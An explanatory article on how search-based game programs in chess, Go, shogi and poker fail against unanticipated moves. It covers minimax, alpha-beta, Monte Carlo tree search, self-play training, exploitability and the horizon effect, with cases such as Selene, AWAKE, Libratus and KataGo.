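# How search-based game programs fail against moves they did not anticipate

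## Game trees, position estimates and learned guidance

Search-based game programs choose moves in board games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by generating possible continuations from the current position and estimating how good the resulting positions are. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and the chess program Deep Blue still followed it when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

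The best programs of this kind now play far above human level, but they can still lose badly when an opponent plays a move the search hardly examined or steers the game into a kind of position that training hardly covered. Explaining these losses requires knowing how the search divides its effort among moves and where its position estimates come from.

### The game tree and minimax

Chess, Go and shogi are two-player games with no chance or hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. All the possible continuations from a position form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, each legal reply is a branch from there, and so on to the end of every possible game. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies.

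If a program had the whole game tree, it could find the best move mechanically, using a procedure called minimax. The finished games at the bottom of the tree have known results. From there, the program works upward one ply at a time, assuming that each player will choose the result that suits them best. A position's value is therefore the maximum of the values directly below it when the program is to move, and the minimum when the opponent is to move.

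In a small example tree, the program can play A or B, and each value is its chance of winning. The opponent has two ordinary replies to A, worth 0.7 and 0.6 to the program, and a rare one worth 0.1. The replies to B are worth 0.5 and 0.55. Under minimax, a move is worth what the opponent's best reply leaves the program, so A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.5. The program therefore picks B, even though both ordinary replies to A would leave it better off than either reply to B.

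Real game trees are too big to search completely. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) put the number of possible move sequences at roughly b^d in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo. Here b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. For chess they take b as about 35 and d as about 80, which gives about 10^123 sequences. For Go the figures are 250 and 150, which give about 10^360. Different sequences often lead to the same position, so there are fewer distinct positions, but Plaat still gives 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. He calculates that working through the chess positions at a billion a second would take 3 × 10^30 years.

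### Stopping early

The program therefore has to cut the tree off long before the games in it end and use an estimate, called the evaluation, in place of the result. In the simplest case, the program looks a fixed number of plies ahead, evaluates every position at that depth, and applies minimax to the estimates as if they were results.

For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand. The usual form is a weighted sum,

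h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where s is the position, each f measures some feature of it and each c says how much that feature counts. In chess the main feature is material (which side has more and better pieces), followed by things like the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king. Such a sum can be computed very fast. It is also static: it takes in the pieces where they stand and misses the capture that comes next. Plaat accordingly describes search and evaluation as making up for each other's defects, since the search follows the captures and the evaluation spares it from following everything to the end.

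The more branches a program can skip, the further ahead it can look. Alpha-beta pruning skips many branches and still returns the exact minimax value. The search carries two bounds down the tree. Alpha is the best value the program can guarantee itself from the branches examined so far, and beta is the lowest value to which the opponent can already limit it. When alpha reaches or passes beta at a position, the remaining branches from that position cannot affect the choice at the root, so the search skips them.

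Suppose the program examines B first in the small tree. It finds replies worth 0.5 and 0.55, so alpha is 0.5. It then turns to A and happens to examine the rare reply first. That reply lets the opponent hold the program to 0.1, whatever the other two replies are worth, while B guarantees 0.5. The search therefore skips the two ordinary replies. If it had started with A, it would have had to examine all five replies.

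The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With w moves in every position and a depth of d plies, plain minimax evaluates w^d positions. Perfect ordering reduces this to about the square root, or exactly w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 according to Plaat, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For ten moves and six plies, this means 1,999 evaluations instead of a million. The program can then search roughly twice as deep with the same effort. Good programs get close to this ideal because the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

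Within the chosen depth, alpha-beta never discards a move that would have changed the answer. Strong chess programs add shortcuts without that guarantee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several in Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 computer chess championship. One searches unpromising-looking moves to a smaller depth. Another assumes that if passing the turn would be good enough for a cutoff, some real move would be too. Both are usually right, but they make even a program that nominally looks at every move rely on guesses about which moves matter.

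### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta never worked well in Go because there are too many moves and nobody managed to write a good evaluation by hand. The method that did work was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. It grows the tree one position at a time and returns most often to the moves that look promising, instead of examining every move to a fixed depth. Plaat recalls that people who had grown up with minimax found this hard to accept, because they had tried every move on the grounds that a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack.

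In its modern form the search relies on two neural networks. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability before any search has taken place. That probability is the move's prior; Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, liken it to a "first glance" at the board. The value network takes a position and returns an evaluation, usually as a chance of winning. The search then repeats four steps, many times over:

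1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest score (the formula comes below), then the highest-scoring reply, and so on, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree, and the policy network supplies the priors of the legal moves there.
3. Evaluation: the value network estimates how good the new position is.
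4. Backup: the program carries the estimate back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one in its visit count, and its average value shifts to take in the new estimate.

One pass through a position is a visit, and the search budget is usually measured in visits per move. When the budget runs out, the program plays the most-visited move at the root.

The name comes from early versions, which had no value network and did the third step by playing the position out to the end with random or nearly random moves. Silver and colleagues still used playouts in AlphaGo, giving equal weight to the value network's estimate and the outcome of one fast playout. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go, used only the network to judge positions.

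The score that governs selection is the PUCT rule. In the form that Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, the program chooses in position s the move a with the largest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average of all estimates returned through move a, from the point of view of the side to move. P(s,a) is the move's prior. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move so far, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all moves in the position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term.

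The first term rewards moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. It grows slowly while the search visits other moves, and shrinks each time the search visits this one. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. One move has a prior of 0.40, 50 visits and an average of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.40 × 10/51, or about 0.63. Another has a prior of 0.10, 4 visits and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.10 × 10/5 = 0.70, and the search visits it next. If its average stays at 0.50, the first move is ahead again once the second has had 7 visits.

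Because the prior multiplies the whole bonus, a move with a tiny prior gets a tiny bonus, and the search may visit other moves many times before trying it once.

Unlike minimax, MCTS averages values over its visits. If the visits in the small tree were spread evenly over all replies, A would score (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3, about 0.47, and B would score 0.525. But at the opponent's positions, the selection rule favours moves that are good for the opponent, so once the search has found the rare reply, it visits that reply more and more often, and A's average falls towards 0.1. For basic versions of MCTS, the values provably converge to those of perfect play as the number of visits grows without limit, which no actual game allows.

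Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because their stray errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the root. This helps to explain how AlphaZero could compete with Stockfish while searching far less. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet lost none of the 100 games of their match. The networks made this possible by directing the search to the right positions, but a search this narrow also depends more heavily on them.

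### How self-play trains the networks

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They also trained a second policy network, which started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games. It was a worse source of priors for the search, however, so a policy can evidently get better at choosing moves while getting worse at directing the search to alternatives. They presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on the single best one.

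The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the stronger policy played against itself. It was first trained on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

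AlphaZero dispensed with human games. It has a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v, and it starts from random settings. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search of 800 simulations for every move. Each position leaves behind two things to learn from: π, the share of visits that each move received in the search, and z, the final result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity small:

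(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights.

The first term is smallest when the value output predicts the result. The second, a sum over the legal moves a, is smallest when the policy output p matches the search probabilities π. Since the search has looked ahead and the policy has not, π is normally an improvement on p. Training p to match π gives the next search better priors, which lead to a better π, and the program gets stronger as this repeats. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

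Without some variety, the loop would soon repeat the same few games. During training, AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the priors at the root and picks moves with probability proportional to their visit counts. In a match, it would always play the most visited move. Even with this variety, the networks learn only from positions that the training games reach. Murphy notes that a program which trains against its current self can overfit to that opponent, and that playing against stored earlier versions makes it more robust, though not immune to attack.

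### The small tree with an error in it

The two networks do different jobs, and an error in either can make the program choose wrongly between A and B. Suppose first that the rare reply's prior is so low that the search never examines it. The program then considers only the opponent's other two replies to A, worth 0.7 and 0.6. It values A at the lower of these, 0.6, and plays A because B is worth only 0.5.

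Now suppose the search does examine the rare reply, but the value network estimates the resulting position at 0.65 when its true value is 0.1. The minimum of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.65 is still 0.6, so the program still plays A.

| What happens to the rare reply | Value of A | Value of B | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined, estimated correctly at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Never examined | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
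| Examined, estimated at 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |

Averaging does not help the program in either case, because any average of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 is at least 0.6, and any average of the values of the two replies to B is at most 0.55.

The first mistake is a search failure, because the program did not search the decisive reply. The second is an evaluation failure, because the search reached the decisive position but the estimate was wrong. The two look the same from outside, since in both cases the program plays the same move with the same confidence and loses to the opponent's reply. Only a record of the visits and estimates inside the search would distinguish them.

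### The rules of Go

Much of the evidence on such failures comes from Go, which has few rules. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their colour on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. Black plays first, and White usually receives a few points in compensation.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain (diagonals do not count). The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. Most rule sets forbid a player to take away the last liberty of his own stones, unless the same move captures opposing stones and so frees a liberty. A player also may not recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

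In Go, "life and death" refers to whether a group of stones can permanently avoid capture. A group usually lives by having two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot play in either one because a stone there would have no liberties while the other eye is open. A group is usually dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it. It may still stay on the board until the game ends, because neither side gains much by playing out a capture that both consider certain.

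A player may pass at any turn, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that it alone surrounds, and the higher total wins. Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which Silver and colleagues used to score AlphaZero's Go games, omit this step. A dead stone that has not been captured counts for its owner, and the empty area around it counts for neither side because it borders both colours. A player who passes too early under these rules can therefore lose a game that he would have won if the dead stones had been removed.

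## What makes an opponent's move unanticipated

In the small tree, the opponent's rare reply to A could beat the program because the search never examined it or because the value network misjudged the resulting position. People call a move "unanticipated" in both cases, and in at least two others. The distinction matters because a remedy for one case often doesn't help with the others.

### Four senses of the word

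A low prior delays the search's first visit to a move, but the move's PUCT bonus grows in the meantime, so with enough visits the search tries every legal move. It may well end up treating a low-prior move as the opponent's best, in which case the program has already anticipated it.

An unexamined move is one that the search has not visited by the time the program must play. A low prior is a common reason, but there are others. An alpha-beta program that stops after twelve plies does not examine the thirteenth, even if the move there is obvious. In MCTS, even a reply with a high prior goes unexamined if the search hardly visits the position before it. After three visits to a position, the search has examined at most two of the replies, because the first visit only adds the position itself to the tree.

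A move can also lead to positions unlike those in training. The policy network may rate such a move highly and the search may visit it thousands of times, but the value network has had little relevant training for evaluating the positions that follow. More visits mostly add estimates of similar positions from the same network, so the errors may not cancel out. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Almost no middle-game position in Go appears exactly in the training data, but the network's estimates are usually good because the shapes on the board resemble shapes it was trained on.

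An opponent's move can be unanticipated because it is missing from the program's model of the game. The program generates a list of legal moves in each position. A move left off that list has no prior probability and no branch in the search tree, so the program cannot reach it however long it searches.

A move can be unanticipated whether or not it is good. Most moves with low priors are weak. An unanticipated move hurts the program only if the resulting position is worse for the program than it estimated when choosing its own move.

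### Moves that the program's model leaves out

The clearest example of a missing move comes from shogi. A pawn, rook or bishop may promote when it enters, leaves or moves within the three rows farthest from its owner. Promotion only strengthens these pieces. A promoted bishop, for example, keeps its diagonal moves and can also move one square forwards, backwards or sideways. Players therefore almost always promote them. The main reason to decline is a rule that forbids giving checkmate by dropping a pawn on the board, which sometimes makes a weaker piece more useful than a stronger one. Programming slides from Kindai University warn students that these non-promotions are easy to forget when writing a move generator.

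The slides' example is a game of 21 March 2015 between the professional Takuya Nagase and the program Selene. Selene put a pawn on the square 2-7, and Nagase captured it with his bishop without promoting, giving check. Selene did not recognise the move and left its king in check, which is illegal and loses the game at once. Nagase appears to have been winning already, so the normal capture, with promotion, would probably have won too. But the bug did not depend on who was winning, and the same kind of check would have beaten Selene even when it was far ahead.

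Selene's programmer could close this gap by adding the missing moves to the list. That is impractical in no-limit poker, because a player may bet any number of chips up to everything he has. The two-player version of Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, most of them due to the range of bet sizes. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University therefore had their program, Libratus, compute a strategy in advance for a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. The professionals could bet amounts that the simplified game did not include.

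Earlier poker programs treated a bet size missing from their simplified game as a nearby size that was included. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets 150, and the program treats the bet as 100. In the simplified game, the program would pay 100 to compete for a final pot of 300, so calling is profitable if it wins more than a third of the time. In the real game, it pays 150 to compete for a final pot of 400, so it needs to win more than 37.5% of the time. With any hand whose chance of winning is between those figures, the program calls and loses money on average. An opponent who knows which sizes the simplified game includes can choose bets that make this error as costly as possible.

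Brown and Sandholm's Libratus still rounded bets early in a hand. Later, when less of the game remained, it added the opponent's actual bet to the tree and solved the rest of the hand again. Overnight, it also added bet sizes that the professionals had been using to its precomputed strategy, so a size that worked one day could be part of the model the next.

Chess, Go and shogi have few enough legal moves in any position that a correct program can list them all. So if a strong program without a bug like Selene's loses to an unanticipated move, the move must be unanticipated in one of the other three senses.

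### Why surprise cannot hurt a perfect player

Minimax does not require any guess about what the opponent will do. Suppose a program could search the whole tree, and the current position has value v. The program picks a move after which every legal reply leaves it with at least v. It can do the same after each reply, so it ends the game with at least v. This holds even if the opponent plays a move that nobody has played before, because the search already included that move.

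In the small tree, such a program plays B and gets 0.5, or 0.55 if the opponent makes the weaker reply. More generally, an odd move against perfect play either leaves the value unchanged or improves it for the program. Checkers is the best-known game in which a program can play perfectly from the first move. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved it and that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

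Minimax guarantees a player only the value of the position, so a perfect player who starts from a lost position still loses to an opponent who makes no mistakes. It also does not guarantee the largest possible win against a weak opponent. A player who knew that his opponent would overlook the rare reply would do better to play A, which leaves him with at least 0.6, but a minimax player would not choose it.

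A program that stops early and uses estimates has a much weaker guarantee. Suppose it examines every move to a fixed depth and every estimate is within ε of the true value. Taking maxima and minima never enlarges the error, so the search's value for each available move is also within ε of the true value, and the move it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Over n moves, the losses can add up to 2εn. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, an ε of 0.005 over 100 moves gives a total of 1, the difference between winning and losing.

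Actual errors rarely combine this badly. But the opponent influences which positions arise, so ε must bound the error even in the worst position he can bring about. Testing the value network on typical positions measures its average error, which can be small even when its worst error is very large. A search that skips moves lacks even this weakened guarantee, because the true value of a position may depend on a move it skipped.

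### The argument that self-play makes programs safe

There is nevertheless a reasonable argument that unanticipated moves should do little harm to a strong self-play program. A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that can punish its mistakes. As it corrects them, it approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited, so the opponent gains nothing from an odd move. Training would have found the move if it were better than the usual ones, and if it is worse, it hurts the opponent.

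The claim about equilibrium is a theorem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game against every possible opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such strategies exist in every finite game of this kind, including games with hidden information, where a player may have to randomise. (With three or more players the guarantee fails, since two of them can hurt the third.)

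What a real program has is at most something close to an equilibrium, and closeness needs a measure. The usual one is exploitability, or how much the best possible opponent of a fixed player gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play. In symbols, the exploitability of a strategy σ is

e(σ) = max u(τ, σ) − v,

where u(τ, σ) is the average result of an opponent who plays strategy τ against σ, the maximum runs over all such strategies, and v is the opponent's result when both sides play perfectly.

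In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, then v is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every time. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is less predictable. An opponent who always chooses paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. It is 0 only if the player chooses all three moves with equal probability.

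A strategy can be almost perfect in the everyday sense and still be as exploitable as possible. A chess program might play perfectly except in one line that loses by force and that any opponent can reach from the starting position. It would lose every game to an opponent who knew the line, despite an excellent record against everyone else. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a chess or Go program exactly, because finding the best opponent would mean solving a game as large as the original. Researchers can only get a lower bound, by training an opponent against the program and measuring how much it gains.

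The premise that self-play approaches equilibrium is much weaker. It holds for some training methods but not for self-play in general. Libratus computed its advance strategy by a form of self-play in which the average strategy over all rounds of training provably converges to an equilibrium, though only of the simplified game. But suppose a program always plays rock, and each new version learns only to beat the one before it. The next version plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and then the cycle returns to rock. A developer who tested each version only against the previous one would see it win every game and record steady progress, even though exploitability stayed at 1 throughout.

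Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A rating system such as Elo, which gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between those numbers, cannot represent such a cycle. If results between strong programs and some unusual opponents form similar cycles, a program's high rating against other strong programs is poor evidence of how it will do against those opponents.

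In Go and chess, nothing is hidden, there is no need to randomise, and every position has a correct move, so a program that learned the correct value of every position would not cycle. But learning all those values is very difficult. AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess, at about 80 plies each, contain at most some 3.5 billion positions, or one in roughly 3 × 10^37 of the number that Plaat gives for chess. The network has to generalise to nearly all the others.

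Self-play training gives a program a biased sample of positions, because the same network plays both sides. If the network wrongly judges a kind of position to be safe, neither side tries to exploit the error, and the games produce no losses to learn from. If it wrongly judges a line to be bad, both sides avoid the line, so the error goes untested. Random noise in training produces an occasional odd move, but one is seldom enough if exploiting the error takes twenty accurate moves and the network undervalues them. Self-play can therefore settle on a strategy that a copy of the program fails to exploit but another opponent could, which means the strategy is not an equilibrium.

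An odd move can therefore help the opponent even when it is slightly worse than the best move. If it is 0.05 worse, the opponent would lose 0.05 against perfect play, but a real program may overrate the resulting position and lose 0.3 on its next decision, leaving the opponent 0.25 ahead. An odd move also need not be bad, as the rare reply in the small tree shows.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

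*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, September 2026) gives some evidence that two programs can score about evenly against each other without being equally hard to exploit, so playing strength may be a poor guide to safety. Rubin worked with Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Each player fights with a deck of 30 cards and cannot see the opponent's hand, so there are about 2^101 possible hidden states at the start of the battle. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses each action with a trained network and does no search during play.

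Rubin built an agent that searches, using networks trained to imitate the runner-up from the same competition. Each turn, the agent generates several plans for the whole turn, samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards, plays out one turn of replies in each, and scores the results with the value network. It then carries out the plan with the best average score. The method has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the hidden cards as known within each sample. It still beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games under the official time limit, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. Without the search, the same network won only 26.8%.

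To test exploitability, Rubin froze each agent in turn and trained an attacker against it with reinforcement learning. The attacker reached a 90% win rate against ByteRL within 50 rounds of training and settled at 90.1%, close to the 90.4% that Haluška and Schmid had found earlier. The attacker trained against the search agent settled at a much lower win rate.

| Frozen agent | Attacker's win rate after training | Highest rate during training |
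|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search agent, 16 sampled versions | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search agent, 64 sampled versions | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Both sides use the same deck and take turns going first, so two perfect players should each win about half their games. The attacker's win rate was at least 40 percentage points above half against ByteRL and about 12 points above half against the more resistant search agent, although Rubin describes the two agents as closely matched.

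That comparison is weaker than it sounds because Rubin trained only one attacker per agent, and a second run might have produced a different win rate. One run each also cannot show whether the agent with 64 samples is easier to exploit than the one with 16. In addition, the search agent knew the opponent's deck list in the attack tests, but not in the games that produced the 50.5% score behind the claim of a close match. With the list, it beat ByteRL 59.6% of the time, so some of the 28-point difference may reflect better information and greater strength. Still, if the agent wins only about 60% of its games against ByteRL, its strength alone probably would not cut an attacker's win rate from 90% to 62%. Rubin did not attack the version that played the 10,000 games.

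The 90.1% win rate matters more for the argument from self-play. ByteRL was trained through large-scale self-play and won its competition, yet it lost that often to an opponent trained specifically against it. Legends of Code and Magic has hidden information, so the result does not carry over directly to chess or Go. But it does show that a program can win a competition while its play is still far from equilibrium.

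### A human win without a blind spot

A loss does not always show that a program is exploitable. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, an open-source program descended from the AlphaZero line, by two games to one. He began every game with two black stones already on the board. According to the Korea Times, this two-stone handicap was worth 18.5 points and gave him a 99% chance of winning before the first move.

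Shin resigned the first game after an unfamiliar approach move from KataGo caused him trouble and a later miscalculation lost him the rest of his lead. Early in the second game, he reduced the chance of similar trouble. When KataGo invaded a corner, the two sides played out a joseki, a standard sequence of moves that professionals know by heart. It ran to 53 moves, took about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin steered the game into the sequence and chose a complex variation of it, whereas Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo started it. Both players must cooperate to play out a joseki, so the accounts may differ only in emphasis.

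This took a large area out of play while Shin was still well ahead. Fewer places remained where KataGo could complicate the game, and Shin had more of his five hours left for them. KataGo had 20 seconds a move. With time left, Shin risked a fight in the centre at move 102, cut a large white group in two and won by 4.5 points. He followed a line that AI analysis had made famous and relied on knowing it accurately, which is nearly the opposite of surprising the program.

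The scores also suggest that KataGo could have lost both games without misjudging anything. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished the second game 4.5 ahead and the third 11.5 ahead, so KataGo recovered about 14 points in one and 7 in the other. It outplayed him in both games, but not by enough to overcome his head start. Even a perfect player will lose to good play after giving away a large enough head start, and the minimax guarantee allows for this.

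Shin thought KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it took no desperate risks when it was behind. That fits a program that chooses moves by assuming strong replies, since it would place little value on a trap that a good opponent would avoid. He also said he was not confident that he could beat it consistently with a two-stone head start. A human player has also beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

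## Threats that lie deeper than the search looks

A depth failure is an error caused by stopping the search before the decisive event. If that event comes even one ply after a fixed-depth search stops, the program's estimates can be badly wrong, and nothing in the search will reveal the error.

In the simplest case, the program misses a winning line because it doesn't search far enough ahead. Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives a position in which White can force checkmate by sacrificing his queen and then playing nine more moves, 19 plies in all. A former world champion found this while playing 20 games at once, and Berliner thought that 99% of chess masters would find it too. The best programs of the time searched about five plies ahead, far enough to reach the loss of the queen but not the checkmate.

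A short search can also choose a bad move because the move delays the damage until after the last ply searched. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, attributes it to an interaction between how the program evaluates positions and its rules for ending the search. The program compares many lines and keeps the one with the best score, so a line whose damage falls just beyond the search has an advantage over one whose damage falls within it.

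### Delaying a loss

Berliner distinguished two forms of the effect. In the negative form, the program delays a loss until it is out of sight.

Suppose a program searches six plies and counts a pawn as 1 point and a bishop as 3. Its bishop is trapped, and the opponent will capture it at ply six. The program can first push a pawn to attack a knight. The opponent's best answer is to capture the pawn, which uses up two plies and leaves everything else as before. The opponent now captures the bishop at ply eight, but the search stops at ply six, with the bishop still on the board.

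| Program's choice | Bishop falls at | Loss found by the search | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the bishop go | Ply 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Give up the pawn first | Ply 8 | 1 | 4 |

The program gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the bishop is again six plies from capture. The lost pawn is now missing from every line the program compares, so it doesn't affect the choice, and giving up a second pawn again looks like losing 1 point instead of 3. Doing so would raise the program's true loss to 5. It stops only when it runs out of delaying moves that lose less than a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

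### Taking a gain too soon

In the positive form of the horizon effect, the program plays for a gain because the refutation lies beyond its search depth. In one of Berliner's examples, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply search sees the pawn move if White puts the knight there at once. If White first exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, these exchanges take four plies and the search ends when the knight arrives on the fifth. The evaluation then gives White credit for the knight's position. Black drives the knight away at ply six, and White has made a pawn exchange that it can't undo.

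Berliner also used the term for taking a real gain too early, when waiting would have made it bigger. In another example, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search advances it immediately, because Black must then give up a knight to stop it. White is then winning, but must still force a difficult checkmate with only a bishop and a knight. Two preparatory bishop moves would have prevented Black from giving up the knight for the pawn and secured a new queen. The search misses this larger gain because it lies beyond the third ply.

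### Quiescence search

Some of these errors are easy to fix. In Berliner's simplest case, a program that searches one ply captures a protected rook with its queen. If a rook counts as 5 and a queen as 9, the search scores the capture as a gain of 5 points, but the opponent takes the queen at ply two, for a net loss of 4.

The standard repair is quiescence search. When the main search reaches its last ply, the program continues with captures only, until neither side has one worth making. Because nobody is obliged to capture, the player to move can also decline and accept the evaluation as it stands. The value of a position s is then

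q(s) = max(h(s), −q(s₁), −q(s₂), …),

where h(s) is the ordinary evaluation and s₁, s₂ and so on are the positions after each available capture. All values are from the point of view of the player to move, so the sign changes with each capture. After the queen takes the rook, the opponent is 5 points down and h(s) is −5. Taking the queen puts him 4 points up, so q(s) is 4. For the program this means −4, and it leaves the rook alone.

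In chess, the extra search ends by itself because each capture removes a piece and captures eventually run out. But it misses threats that begin with a quiet move. It also fails in the six-ply example, because the program has the move after ply six and can decline to capture. The search then uses an evaluation that still counts the bishop.

Berliner's best-known position shows how a program can miss a threat even with quiescence search. A black pawn attacks a white bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but a second black pawn then advances to c4 and traps it. A three-ply main search covers the retreat, the pawn's advance and any White reply, and the quiescence search adds the capture of the bishop. The program therefore looks for something better and finds a pawn move that attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3, and the three plies are used up. The quiescence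 search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because Black must first advance the pawn to c4, which is not a capture. The program concludes that it has saved the bishop by giving up a pawn.

In Berliner's analysis, quiescence search divides the tree into a zone where the program examines every kind of move and a zone where it examines only captures. The program can then miss a problem by postponing it from the first zone to the second.

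### Search extensions

A search extension lengthens selected lines beyond the normal depth. Richard Greenblatt, whose chess program entered human tournaments in the 1960s, used an early version. Whenever the search found a new best line, his program followed that line for two more plies to check that its advantage lasted. This check shows that the bishop on a4 has not been saved, because the pawn can still advance to c4. But according to Berliner, this check can't deal with threats that take two or more moves to carry out.

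In the six-ply example, Greenblatt's extension would also find that the bishop falls at ply eight if the program gives up one pawn. But if the program can give up two pawns in the same line, the bishop falls at ply ten. Even when extended to ply eight, the search finds only the loss of the pawns, which at 2 points looks better than losing the bishop for 3. The true loss is 5 points, because the program loses both pawns and the bishop.

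If the program had only pawns to give up, ten plies would be enough, because a third pawn would bring the visible loss to 3 and the delay would no longer look worthwhile. But with about 35 legal moves in each position, going from six plies to ten multiplies the work of plain minimax by about 1.5 million, and even that of perfectly ordered alpha-beta by 1,225. Some delays also lose no material. A check, for example, uses up two plies because it forces a reply.

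Check extensions, which the Chessprogramming wiki describes as designed especially to reduce horizon effects, extend the search along lines that contain checks, so that the checks use up less of the normal depth. Singular extensions do the same for a move that is much better than all its alternatives, since a player with only one good move is effectively forced to play it. Neither extension helps when the decisive threat consists of quiet moves with several reasonable replies. The wiki quotes the computer chess researcher Tony Marsland, who still called the horizon effect "an unresolved defect" in 1992, almost two decades after Berliner named it.

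Berliner tried a more radical solution in his own program, CAPS-II. It applied the same rules for choosing moves throughout the tree and was meant to stop when a line had settled, instead of at a preset depth. To keep the search manageable, it considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position. It regularly searched to ten plies, when the best programs reached five, and solved problems that they could not. But it also overlooked more moves near the root, so it missed problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

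### Akutsu against AWAKE

In shogi, a player who captures a piece can use a later turn to drop it on almost any empty square as their own. This makes quiescence harder to establish than in chess, because a drop can upset a position in which no captures are pending. A player can also drop a piece deep in enemy territory, where it may do great damage or become trapped.

On 11 April 2015, the professional Chikara Akutsu played the program AWAKE in the last game of a five-game match between professionals and programs. The match, in which Selene had left its king in check three weeks earlier, was tied at two games each. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) records that Akutsu won, with five hours allowed to each side. AWAKE was strong enough to come third in the computer championship the following month.

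Takizawa gives only the result. By the usual account, Akutsu deliberately left a gap in his camp and AWAKE dropped a bishop into it. The bishop could not escape, and Akutsu could have captured it some moves later. AWAKE's developer, Ryōichi Kose, resigned on the program's behalf after 21 moves, counting each side's moves separately. The trap was already public because an amateur had used the same idea shortly before the match, at an event that offered amateurs a million yen for beating AWAKE, and had won the prize. Kose couldn't remove the weakness because the rules did not allow him to change the program after it had qualified.

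This account fits the horizon effect well. The drop brings an immediate benefit, while the opponent needs several quiet moves to catch the bishop, which gives the program many chances to play delaying moves. Leading shogi programs of the period nominally searched some 20 plies or more, but they did not follow every line that far. The moves do not show how far AWAKE followed this line. It may have missed the capture, or it may have found it and underestimated the damage. Kose resigned before the capture took place.

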